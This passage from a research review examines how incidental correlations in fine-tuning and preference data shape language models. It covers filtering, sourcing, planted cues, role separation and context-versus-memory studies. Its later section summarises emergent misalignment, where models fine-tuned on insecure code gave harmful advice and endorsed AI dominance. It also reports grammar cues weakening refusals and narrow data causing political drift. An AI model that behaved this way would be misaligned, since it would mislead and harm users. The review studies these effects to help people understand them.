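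In a closer test without a judge, the researchers sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and took each chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. Compared with single model pairs, this raised the average gain for three of the four models they trained, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B, but lowered it from 0.14 to 0.06 for Mistral-7B. The change also altered the quality gap within pairs, so variety of style is a plausible cause of the improvement but not the only one. Variety also cannot remove a habit that most strong models share. If models in the higher tiers generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

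Using one model for both responses removes more of the cue. Sun and colleagues could tell two models of different families apart in 96% to 99.9% of cases and two sizes of Qwen2.5 apart in 63% to 86%. When the same model wrote both sets of responses with different sampling methods, accuracy was only 50% to 60%. But a judge who prefers longer responses when choosing the better one will make length a cue again.

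Pairs from one model can also teach something other than correctness. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes DPO on pairs of maths solutions from a single 4-billion-parameter model, in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Each combination raised the trained model's score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. It remains unclear which other differences between the solutions mattered.

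### Pairs that differ in fewer ways

A developer can also try to leave fewer incidental differences in each pair. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts, then had GPT-4-turbo improve each answer with minimal changes. They used the revised answer as the chosen one. For comparison, they also made pairs in which GPT-4-turbo wrote its own answer from scratch, and pairs in which it judged two answers from Llama.

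They then trained Llama on each set, with DPO and with a variant called APO-zero, which explicitly pushes the probability of chosen responses up and that of rejected ones down. The table gives the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over checkpoints:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | −1.7 | +2.9 |
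| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | −6.9 | −2.7 |
| Better of two Llama answers | The other one | +0.6 | 0.0 |

With either method, revisions did about five points better than answers written from scratch, although GPT-4-turbo supplied the chosen response in both sets. Plain instruction tuning on the answers it wrote from scratch raised the score by 0.5, so the damage seems to come from their contrast with Llama's answers. This fits the idea that preference training can reinforce any difference that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses. But revisions did better than ordinary judged pairs only with APO-zero.

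Revision also introduces cues. DPO on the revised pairs made Llama's responses 966 characters longer on average, compared with 341 for DPO on the judged pairs. The revisions presumably added more text than they removed, so length still predicted the label.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example from preference data about images. In one dataset, POVID, each rejected response is a correct answer with false details inserted. Judging such a pair should require the image, but a reward model given no images was right 99.5% of the time. Li and colleagues traced part of this accuracy to inserted descriptions that had nothing to do with the question. Length doesn't explain it, because the chosen response was longer in only 31.5% of pairs and accuracy stayed high after they balanced the lengths. A reward model trained on POVID with the images had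 an accuracy as low as 47.8% on other datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

Making the two responses in a pair too similar can also hurt performance. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) describes a marked drop in performance when two similar decoding methods produced nearly the same summary for both sides of a pair, and attributes part of the drop to that similarity.

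### Filtering

Discarding bad records can create a correlation between two properties that were unrelated. Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers in which accuracy and length are independent, with 250 in each of the four groups. A reviewer finds and removes the short inaccurate answers but misses the long ones, perhaps because mistakes are easier to spot in a short text:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Share accurate before | Share accurate after |
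|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 250 | 250, all removed | 50% | 100% |
| Long | 250 | 250 | 50% | 50% |

The reviewer hasn't changed any answers, but the correlation between being short and being accurate has gone from 0 to 0.5, and overall accuracy has risen from 50% to 67%. If the reviewer catches only some of the short wrong answers, the correlation is weaker but still there, as with the film reviews that mention "amazing". Removing short and long wrong answers at the same rate would have created no correlation.

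The developer might then build preference pairs by pairing an accurate answer with an inaccurate one. Half of the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones would be short, so by the formula for pairs, a rule that favours short answers would be right 75% of the time. A reward model could learn to give short answers higher scores, even though the filter was meant to improve accuracy.

Filtering against a known cue can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues considered removing every contradiction that contains "no" from an NLI dataset. The word would then appear mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so it would predict that the label is not contradiction. They suggest balancing a cue across the labels instead.

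In the main example for assistants, researchers deliberately filtered the restaurant reviews to link "ambiance" with a positive label. Ordinary quality filters could create similar correlations by accident, since many depend on length, formatting or a judge's score, but how often they do so has to be inferred.

### Sourcing

Teams often collect data on a subject from places where people discuss it. If the questions and answers about garden pests all come from a forum for organic growers, nearly every answer will advise against pesticides. This creates a prompt–response correlation between pests and advice against pesticides, even if each answer is sensible. Adding a few hundred answers from commercial farmers would weaken the correlation.

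SNLI shows a milder version of this effect. Its captions came from personal photographs, many of them of dogs, which probably explains why "outdoors" indicates entailment and "cat" indicates contradiction. In preference data, the people who choose between responses are part of the source, which may be why LMArena and PRISM favour opposite tones. Models might also pick up a community's wider views along with a topic, which could explain political drift in models trained on financial advice, but none of this evidence shows that they do.

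### When curation removes correlations

Curation can also weaken a correlation if the curators know what to look for. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, listed phrases in SNLI's hypotheses that go with one label more often than a chosen threshold, and removed every training example that contained one. They compared the result with random samples of the same size, using InferSent, an older NLI model without pretraining. In the easy test examples, such phrases point to the right label, and in the hard ones they point to a wrong one (accuracy in %):

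| Training data | Share kept | All test examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| Filtered at 70% | 43.8% | 80.9 | 86.4 | 61.5 |
| Random sample of the same size | 43.8% | 82.8 | 96.9 | 56.0 |
| Filtered at 50% | 4.0% | 66.9 | 64.6 | 56.0 |
| Random sample of the same size | 4.0% | 76.4 | 93.8 | 48.7 |

With the milder filter, the model did better on hard examples than a model trained on all the data, but scored 3.6 points lower overall. Some of that drop doesn't mean the model got worse at the task, because the ordinary test set contains the same cues and using them raises the score. The stricter filter discarded 96% of the data. It nearly closed the gap between easy and hard examples, but mostly by making the model worse on the easy ones.

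Omitting examples from guidelines and drawing responses from more models can also reduce correlations, because both let an incidental feature vary while the task or label stays the same. Neither requires a list of suspect phrases. Much ordinary quality control has the opposite effect. A team that keeps only its best writers, strongest model and clearest template improves the individual records but makes them more alike.

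It is therefore plausible that curation tends to add correlations nobody is looking for and remove some that people already suspect. Uncurated data also has incidental correlations, and each of these studies compares versions of a single step, so it is unknown whether data has more incidental correlations after a whole pipeline than before it.

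## Experiments that plant a correlation or remove the instruction

The most direct way to find out what a model learns from a feature of its training data is to change that feature and retrain the model. Researchers have removed the meaning from instructions to see whether models needed it, and planted correlations to see whether models would rely on them. Other experiments trace a shortcut back to a correlation that nobody planted.

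### Training without meaningful instructions

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) used NatInst-V2, a collection of language tasks with 756 for training and 119 new ones for testing. Each prompt contains a task definition, one or two solved examples and the input. Their main model was a 770-million-parameter version of T5.

One experiment reduced the prompt's definition of each classification task to a list of the allowed labels and deleted the definitions of all other tasks. The other kept the definitions but replaced the solved example with one that had the right format and a wrong answer.

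Neither change made much difference. Models trained and tested with reduced definitions did almost as well as models given full ones, with either 10 or 800 training examples per task. Training with incorrect solved examples worked about as well as training with correct ones up to 50 training examples per task, and slightly less well with 200 or more.

Much of the benefit of tuning seems to have come from learning the format of the answers. Before tuning, T5 gave one of the allowed labels on classification tasks only 27% of the time, and the right label 12.8% of the time. Tuning on a single example per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. Picking an allowed label at random would be right 42.6% of the time, so the model may have learned little from that one example except which labels were allowed. With 200 examples per task, its accuracy reached 52%.

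These experiments don't show that models ignore instructions, because each prompt still contained enough information to infer the task. Prompts without the definition had two correct examples, and prompts with a wrong example had the full definition. A model that could work out the task from either would have passed both tests. The tuned models did use the solved examples, since their scores fell when the examples were wrong at test time.

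Results on larger models also limit the conclusion. LLaMA-7B, trained on the same data, got 59.2% of classification answers right with full definitions and 56.6% with reduced ones, both well above guessing. Alpaca, a LLaMA model tuned on more varied requests, depended on definitions in tasks that had no list of labels. Its word overlap with reference answers on those tasks fell from a score of 44.4 to 34.8 without the definition.

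*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* describes an experiment in which Llama-2-7B was trained on 1,030 responses with the instructions left blank. In comparisons judged by another model, its answers beat those of an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The pretrained model won 2.4% of the time. Adding three handwritten rules to the pretrained model raised its win rate to 24.4%. The rules gradually increased the probability of ending the response, penalised repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens.

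The likely explanation is that pretraining had already taught the model which responses suit which instructions. Pretrained Llama gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than another instruction's response in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after tuning. Kung and Peng were therefore probably right that tuning adds little understanding of instructions, but tuned models may still have that understanding from pretraining. If tuning mainly teaches what a response should look like, models should easily pick up incidental properties of the responses they are tuned on.

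### One sentence pattern per subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted a correlation between a prompt's grammar and its subject area. They described grammar by part-of-speech patterns, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a noun. Earlier work had found that such patterns recur often in training data.

The training data came from Wikipedia facts, each linking a subject to an object, such as Paris to France. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, had its own sentence pattern, worded vaguely to avoid hinting at the subject area. For example, prompts about countries took the form "{SUBJ} is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to supply the country. The final dataset had 21,606 examples covering 10,225 subjects.

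The researchers trained three sizes of OLMo-2 and tested them with five variants of each prompt:

- Exact prompts repeated the training wording.
- Synonym prompts kept the pattern but used similar words, as in "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to".
- Antonym prompts kept the pattern but used words with opposite meanings.
- Disfluent prompts filled the pattern with random words, as in "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under".
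- Paraphrases kept the meaning but changed the pattern.

They then repeated the tests with patterns borrowed from another kind of fact, for instance by asking about a country in the pattern for genres. The table gives accuracy for the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2:

| Model | Pattern | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Own | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
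| 1B | Borrowed | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B | Own | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B | Borrowed | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B | Own | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B | Borrowed | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

With a borrowed pattern, accuracy on exact prompts fell by about half at every model size. The pretrained versions of OLMo-2 behaved much the same after this training. The models had learned to associate the form of the prompt with a kind of answer.

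It is less clear whether this counts as a mistake. Because the wording was vague and each pattern went with one kind of fact, only the pattern indicated which fact the model should give. In one sample, the subject was Catalonia and the expected answer was Spain, but the pattern came from prompts about what kind of thing the subject is. The model answered "province", which, by the conventions of the training data, is a reasonable answer to the question the pattern stood for. In an ordinary request, the words would identify the question and the grammar would be incidental. Training a comparison model on the same facts, with the patterns shuffled among them, would show how much of the drop comes from the one-to-one match.

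Shaib and colleagues also conclude that syntax can override meaning, because accuracy on antonym prompts stayed at 0.90 or higher with the original pattern. But the antonyms often barely change the meaning. The antonym prompt for countries says the subject is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" the object, which, if anything, means they are connected. Other antonym prompts do reverse the meaning, with phrases such as "rarely connects to", but no other country is clearly the right answer, so a model that understood the sentence might still give the one it knows.

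The results on disfluent prompts are harder to explain by grammar alone. These prompts have the same part-of-speech pattern as the exact ones, but accuracy on them was only 0.13 to 0.24. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on syntax should stay accurate on both antonym and disfluent prompts. The models probably also used the specific words or the sentence's general meaning.

Memorisation is an alternative explanation for the antonym result in the table, but it can't explain the drop with borrowed patterns. As Shaib and colleagues point out, a model that had only memorised which subject goes with which object should do well with any pattern. But a model that has stored the link between Paris and France may complete any readable sentence about Paris with "France" unless something in the prompt indicates a different kind of answer.

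### The same patterns in released models

To look for this reliance in models they hadn't trained, Shaib and colleagues used tasks from FlanV2, a collection of prompts built from templates that is part of Tülu 3's training data. They tried each input with many templates. If a model gave the right answer with a template's exact wording, that template counted as in-domain for that input. If it gave a wrong answer, the template counted as cross-domain. The researchers then replaced words in both groups with synonyms (accuracy):

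| Model | Tweet sentiment: in-domain | Tweet sentiment: cross-domain | NLI: in-domain | NLI: cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The sorting makes these drops hard to interpret. If a model fails on a template because the request is confusing, it will probably fail again when a few words change. Any model whose mistakes depend on wording would therefore show a drop, whether or not it has learned to connect the grammar with a subject area. The results are also uneven. On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini did better on antonym prompts in the cross-domain group (0.70) than in the in-domain group (0.47). Shaib and colleagues call their findings on GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained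 on these tasks.

Some individual answers are stronger evidence. For example, when GPT-4o-mini was given a favourable tweet and asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", it answered that the attitude was positive. The antonym does change the correct answer here, although a model might reasonably treat such an odd question as a mistake. Shaib and colleagues also report that links between grammar and subject area can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

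### Irrelevant words and narrow answers

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, made nine training sets and planted a pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. Three sets covered constrained writing, two covered maths and four covered answering questions about a document. In some sets, the chosen answers contained an irrelevant word or a date that the rejected ones lacked. In others, the chosen answers came from a narrow range, such as numbers from 1 to 5.

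By the formula for preference pairs, the planted word would identify the chosen answer 55% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, if it were equally common on both sides of all the other pairs. The researchers trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on each set. They used instruction tuning on the chosen answers, DPO, and KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. This gave 162 trained models in total. The table shows average accuracy over the three sizes, in %, with 10% and then 90% of the data affected:

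| Planted pattern | Instruction tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: common word in correct answers | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: all answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: particular word in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
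| Documents: answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: every chosen answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing: vocabulary of three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

In the two remaining writing tasks, nearly every model scored close to zero, so they reveal nothing about the planted patterns.

Irrelevant words and dates barely affected accuracy, but training mostly on examples whose response was "no answer" made the instruction-tuned models far less accurate. This is unsurprising, since models learn whatever nearly all the responses in their instruction-tuning data share.

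No method was best throughout. DPO and KTO did better on maths, and instruction tuning did better on most document questions. Robustness depends on how much a score changes between 10% and 90%, not on how high it is. DPO's scores hardly changed in any row, possibly because DPO hardly changed the models. Its learning rate was about a seventh of instruction tuning's, and it went through the data once instead of three times. Its scores on document questions were between 28% and 31% whatever the researchers planted. They did not report the models' scores before training or after training on clean data, which would help to settle how much DPO changed the models.

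The planted features were also sometimes relevant. In the sample pair for dates, the question is when a motorcycle racer made his world championship debut, so the date is the answer. The words planted in maths solutions included "the" and "in", which most solutions contain anyway. The test measured only whether answers were correct, so a model that had learned to put a needless date in every answer could still get full marks.

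### Which of two features a model learns

When two features predict the label equally well in the training data, the model's choice between them reveals its own bias. In a set of informal experiments, Qwen3-1.7B learned to sort passages into two arbitrary categories. In one experiment, the first category contained only Spanish code and the second only English prose. When the model was then given Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

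The experiments covered 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. For features $A$ and $B$, let $D_{AB}$ be the average log-odds with which the model follows $A$ instead of $B$ on the mixed passages. A single number for each feature, its strength $s$, predicts most of these results:

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Each feature has a strength, like a chess player's rating, and the difference between two strengths gives the odds that the model follows the stronger feature. A difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. Strengths estimated from all the other pairs predicted the winner of a new pair 92.4% of the time.

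The strongest features included language and the replacement of letters with digits throughout a passage, while lying, flattery and harmful advice were among the weakest. After training on emotional lies and unemotional truths, for example, the model classified an unemotional passage as truthful even though every sentence in it was false, because it had learned to sort by tone. Simplicity bias would predict this, since tone is visible in almost every sentence and recognising a lie takes knowledge of the subject.

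A feature's strength can vary somewhat with how it is paired with another feature. The model learned mood when it had to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones, but it learned confidence when it had to separate confident, sad passages from hesitant, happy ones. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of training runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

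These results need independent confirmation. AI agents carried out most of the work, and the researcher who designed the experiments thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong. The main experiments tested how a model sorts text, and only a smaller follow-up tested how it writes. In that follow-up, models learned to reply differently to the two categories, such as cheerfully to one and gloomily to the other. They usually told the categories apart by the same feature. DPO and instruction tuning favoured the same features when one feature was clearly stronger.

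### Telling the developer's text from the user's

An assistant receives a conversation as one long text. Special markers separate the system message, which contains the developer's instructions, from the user's messages. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined whether training teaches a model to use these markers.

They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions. In each example, the user's text could be read as a request, but the right response treated it as input to the task in the system instruction. One system instruction was to decide whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or hypothetical. The user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", and the right response was "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question.

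After training, the model followed the system message much more often. The researchers then swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The model's responses stayed largely the same, although they should have changed if it relied on the markers. In the training data, certain types of task, such as summarising or checking grammar, had always appeared in the system message, and the model had apparently learned to obey those types of task wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data made it much better at following the system message.

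A second shortcut remained because every system message in the training data began with the task, so an instruction's position also indicated its role. When the researchers put general statements such as "You are an AI assistant" before the task, the model's success on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. It fell much less when they put the same statements after the task.

The meaning of the added statements might have distracted the model, so the researchers also tested distance alone. In one test they inserted blank filler, and in another they left the text unchanged but altered the position numbers that encode word order. In both tests, the further the task was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction.

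This experiment is closer to ordinary data curation than the experiments with planted words. The researchers designed their examples to teach the difference between roles, and discovered only by testing the trained model that it could tell the roles apart by task type and position. But the dataset was small and narrow, so released assistants with more varied training may not rely on the same two shortcuts.

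### Supplied text and remembered facts

When a user supplies a document and asks about it, a model can sometimes answer correctly from memory. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Context-Parametric Inversion* with a passage about someone who loved playing the violin. The model needs the passage to name the instrument if the person is an unknown Emmy, but may be able to answer without it if the person is Einstein. Training examples like the Einstein one reward the model equally for using the passage and for answering from memory.

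Goyal and colleagues tested whether models relied on the prompt or on what they had learned earlier by giving them text that contradicted well-known facts. They also gave instructions that went against a familiar saying, such as to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". As Llama-2-7B trained on an early Tülu dataset, the rate at which it followed the supplied text or instruction rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Its scores on standard benchmarks kept rising long after this decline began. The same rise and fall occurred with two other instruction datasets and two other model families.

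Goyal and colleagues attribute this to a change in which examples produce the most error during training. Early on, the model does badly on examples that require the supplied text, so these dominate the updates and the model learns to use the text. Once it does well on them, more of the remaining error comes from examples where memory also helps. The model can reduce that error by relying on memory, and this reliance carries over to cases where memory and text conflict. They derived this sequence mathematically for a simplified one-layer model.

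Goyal and colleagues also rule out two simpler explanations for the decline. It still occurred when they removed any overlap between facts in the training and test data, so the model hadn't just memorised the tested facts. It also occurred when they trained only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca's examples that include a supplied text, so a shortage of such examples wasn't the cause either. Later training undid most of the earlier improvement, but Llama still ended up following the text slightly more often than before tuning.

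Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found a related problem in released models. They hid a sentence in a long text and tested whether eight models could retrieve it. Most did worse after instruction tuning but recovered when the researchers removed the user and assistant markers from the prompt, so tuning had not destroyed the ability to find the sentence. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recalled 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them.

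With the markers present, the models also gave less attention weight to the user's text. Increasing this weight by hand raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall to 93.8%, recovering a little less than half of the loss. The researchers suspect that the models learned this from training examples they could answer from memory, and they found that few examples in common open datasets depended on the supplied text. This fits Goyal and colleagues' account, but the link to the training data is less direct. Removing the markers also makes a prompt look more like pretraining text, which might help for other reasons.

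Training can also push a model the other way. According to *Dancing in Chains* (2024), tuning the assistant Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful to such texts but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter answers explain only part of this drop. On one set of 1,000 requests, scores fell by 36.8% overall and by 22.0% where answer length changed little. Lee, Yoon and colleagues likewise found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained with supplied texts relied more on those texts and less on their stored knowledge.

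Neither following the text nor relying on memory is always wrong. If someone asks what a contract says, the model should follow the contract even when its terms are unusual. But if someone pastes in an article that gives the wrong date for the start of a war and asks when the war began, following the text gives the wrong answer. Training data in which text and memory always agree can't teach a model to tell these situations apart.

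### From planted correlations to natural ones

Unlike an audit, an experiment that plants a correlation can show that the correlation changes a model's behavior, provided that a comparison model is trained on the same data without it. The experiments with sentence patterns and irrelevant words had no such comparison model, so they show more about what models can learn than about how much the planted correlation changed them.

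Planted correlations are also often perfect, which makes them a special case. Suppose a cue in the prompt correctly predicts whether the response should contain code in a share $q$ of the examples, and is equally reliable for both answers. A model that used nothing else could not get its average loss on that prediction below

$$H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

With a perfect cue, this minimum is zero, so a model that has fully learned the cue has no error left to learn anything else from. For a cue that holds 99% of the time, the minimum is 0.06. At 85%, about how often "elucidate" goes with the coding dataset in Tülu 3, it is 0.42, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Most of the error therefore remains, and the model can reduce it by learning what the request is about. A strong effect from a perfect planted cue may therefore overstate the effect of a natural one, although Tülu 3 did learn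 the "elucidate" cue.

In the feature-strength experiments, the number of passages that broke the correlation mattered more than their share. If the same is true of instruction tuning, the 300 or so uses of "elucidate" outside the coding dataset offer some protection, while a small batch with two or three exceptions could be riskier even if its correlation is no stronger. Nobody seems to have tested this on an ordinary instruction dataset.

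Natural cues also come in groups. A batch of coding requests has its own vocabulary, prompt format and subject, and a model may use each of them a little. A planted word is usually the only cue, and its dataset usually makes up the whole last round of training instead of a small part of a large mixture. As with challenge sets, researchers have to think of a cue before they can plant it, so these experiments can't show how common natural correlations are.

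A better test would plant the same cue at several strengths, including zero, in an ordinary instruction mixture, then measure how often the trained model reproduces the cue and whether its answers get worse. Researchers could also remove a natural correlation, for example by rewording the coding prompts that contain "elucidate", and retrain the model. Goyal and colleagues came closest to this when they removed particular kinds of examples from ordinary instruction data and checked whether the decline still occurred.

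## Narrow datasets with broad effects

An assistant trained only on apologetic billing replies might also apologise when asked for a pasta recipe. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments to test for this kind of spread, training a model on one subject and testing it on others. The property that the training responses shared often spread to subjects absent from the data, sometimes in a more extreme form.

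### Insecure code

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning models (training them further on a small dataset) on coding answers with hidden security flaws. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the models also gave harmful advice and supported AI dominance when asked questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the rate as roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and about 50% for GPT-4.1. The effect also appeared in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

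According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The secure code result shows that fine-tuning on programming isn't enough to cause the effect. The educational result is more informative, because that dataset keeps the flawed code but changes what it implies about whoever wrote it. A flawed program suggests a helpful author when it is supplied for a lesson, but not when the flaw is slipped into a customer's program. Inoculation prompting, a remedy in which the training prompt itself asks for the unwanted trait, relies on a similar change of framing.

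The measured size of the effect depends heavily on whether researchers count incoherent answers. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* repeated the experiment on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a judge model rated 59.1% of the answers as misaligned. Removing incoherent answers reduced the figure to 4.0%, so most of the answers rated as misaligned were incoherent.

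*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that four models trained on three other harmful datasets gave misaligned answers at rates between 16.67% and 35.00%, while models trained on aligned versions of the data rarely did. The study also found that training changed only 7% to 27% of the models' internal features. In every model, training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, and role-play in which the model stops being an assistant. These features describe a kind of speaker more than a subject, which would explain why the behaviour isn't confined to code.

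A few flawed programs in a large coding dataset probably wouldn't have this effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o became misaligned only when about 75% of the coding answers were incorrect. For health advice, about 25% was enough.

### Training data without harmful content

Even harmless training data can have broad effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues found that training a model on archaic bird names led it to give nineteenth-century answers on other subjects, and that training on Israeli dishes led to partisan political answers. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* notes that training in one of their experiments strengthened broad features that were active even on unrelated inputs.

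Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used data closer to what a business might collect. They wrote left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set. They also made smaller sets on practical business questions and on workplace policy. A judge model then scored the political lean of answers on ten other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. Positive numbers in the table are shifts to the left of the original GPT-4.1:

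| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.17 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.19 |
| Business and finance, left-leaning | 62 | +0.13 |
| Business and finance, right-leaning | 62 | −0.14 |
| Workplace advice that stresses systemic causes | 50 | +0.15 |

The left- and right-leaning models were trained on the same questions, so the difference between them must come from the answers in the training data. The models' own answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Training on the balanced economics data also shifted the model to the right of the original. That data may have been imperfectly balanced, or economics as a subject may account for part of the right-leaning model's shift.

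Some answers were far more extreme than anything in the data. On eight open questions about the model's views of various groups of people, the judge found extreme content in 28% of the right-leaning economics model's answers and in none of the original model's. The effect was weaker in Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model, which moved by −0.04 and +0.09.

Graham and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with placing five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. On economics questions, the prompt reproduced most of the shift. On other subjects, it usually moved the model in the same direction, but much less. Prompting takes little compute, so a developer could use it to preview the effects of training, although fine-tuning may still shift the model's answers on subjects where the prompt had no effect.

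In a further experiment, the researchers separated tone from content by rewriting accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the facts. The model trained on the rewritten answers pushed back less against dangerous delusions, with its score falling from 0.74 to 0.58. It also scored as more credulous about health, history and the weather. But its credulity score also rose by 0.27 on the control questions, where it should not have changed, so the judge's scores may partly reflect the tone itself.

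*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) likewise reports that fine-tuning on one political topic changes a model's stance on others. This is less surprising, because people's views on different political topics tend to be correlated, and a model can learn those correlations in pretraining.

### Financial advice from Reddit

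In these experiments, researchers or their models wrote the training answers. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues instead used text that people had written for their own purposes. They filtered 250,000 Reddit documents about finance, from 43 forums, down to 16,358, and GPT-4o classified the political lean of each. The training set combined all 2,385 right-leaning documents with 1,022 neutral ones, so 70% leaned right and none leaned left.

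They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small assistant model, on this set for one epoch. They then collected 600 continuations of prompts on political topics other than finance, including healthcare, immigration and gun control. GPT-4o scored each continuation as 1 if it leaned right, 0 if it leaned left and 0.5 if it was neutral or mixed. The average rose from 0.336 before training to 0.473 afterwards. When prompted to continue a sentence about the proper role of government, the trained model generated a claim that some legislators were trying to force all Americans into socialism. The original model had generated a conventional answer about protecting rights and providing education.

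The shift is fairly large, but on average it moved the model's answers only from left-leaning to nearly balanced (0.473, where 0.5 is neutral). Strongly partisan continuations like the one about socialism may be a minority.

The researchers used natural text but deliberately skewed the selection, raising the share of right-leaning documents from about 15% of the filtered collection to 70% by leaving out most of the others. Ordinary sourcing could produce a similar skew by accident, but this experiment doesn't show how often that happens. It also had no comparison model trained on neutral or left-leaning Reddit posts, so some of the drift could come from training on Reddit's style of argument, whatever its politics.

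### Finding the shared property in the weights

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a developer can find such a property without knowing in advance what it is. Their method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune that leaves each of the model's weight matrices fixed and learns a small addition $\Delta W$ to it. Any such addition can be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

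Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the matrix's input, the matching $u_i$ is what the model adds to the output when that pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest.

Each training example moves the weights in some direction. Examples about mortgages, pensions and taxes move them in different directions, so their effects spread over many parts of the sum. If the examples also share a political slant, the slant moves the weights in the same direction every time, and its effects add up. The strongest part, $u_1 v_1^{\top}$, should then represent the slant.

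Their theorem states when this works. Let $u_S$ and $v_S$ be the true directions for the shared property, $\bar\alpha$ the average strength of its push, $\lVert\mu\rVert$ the size of the average push from the task, and $r$ the number of directions over which the task is spread. Apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows,

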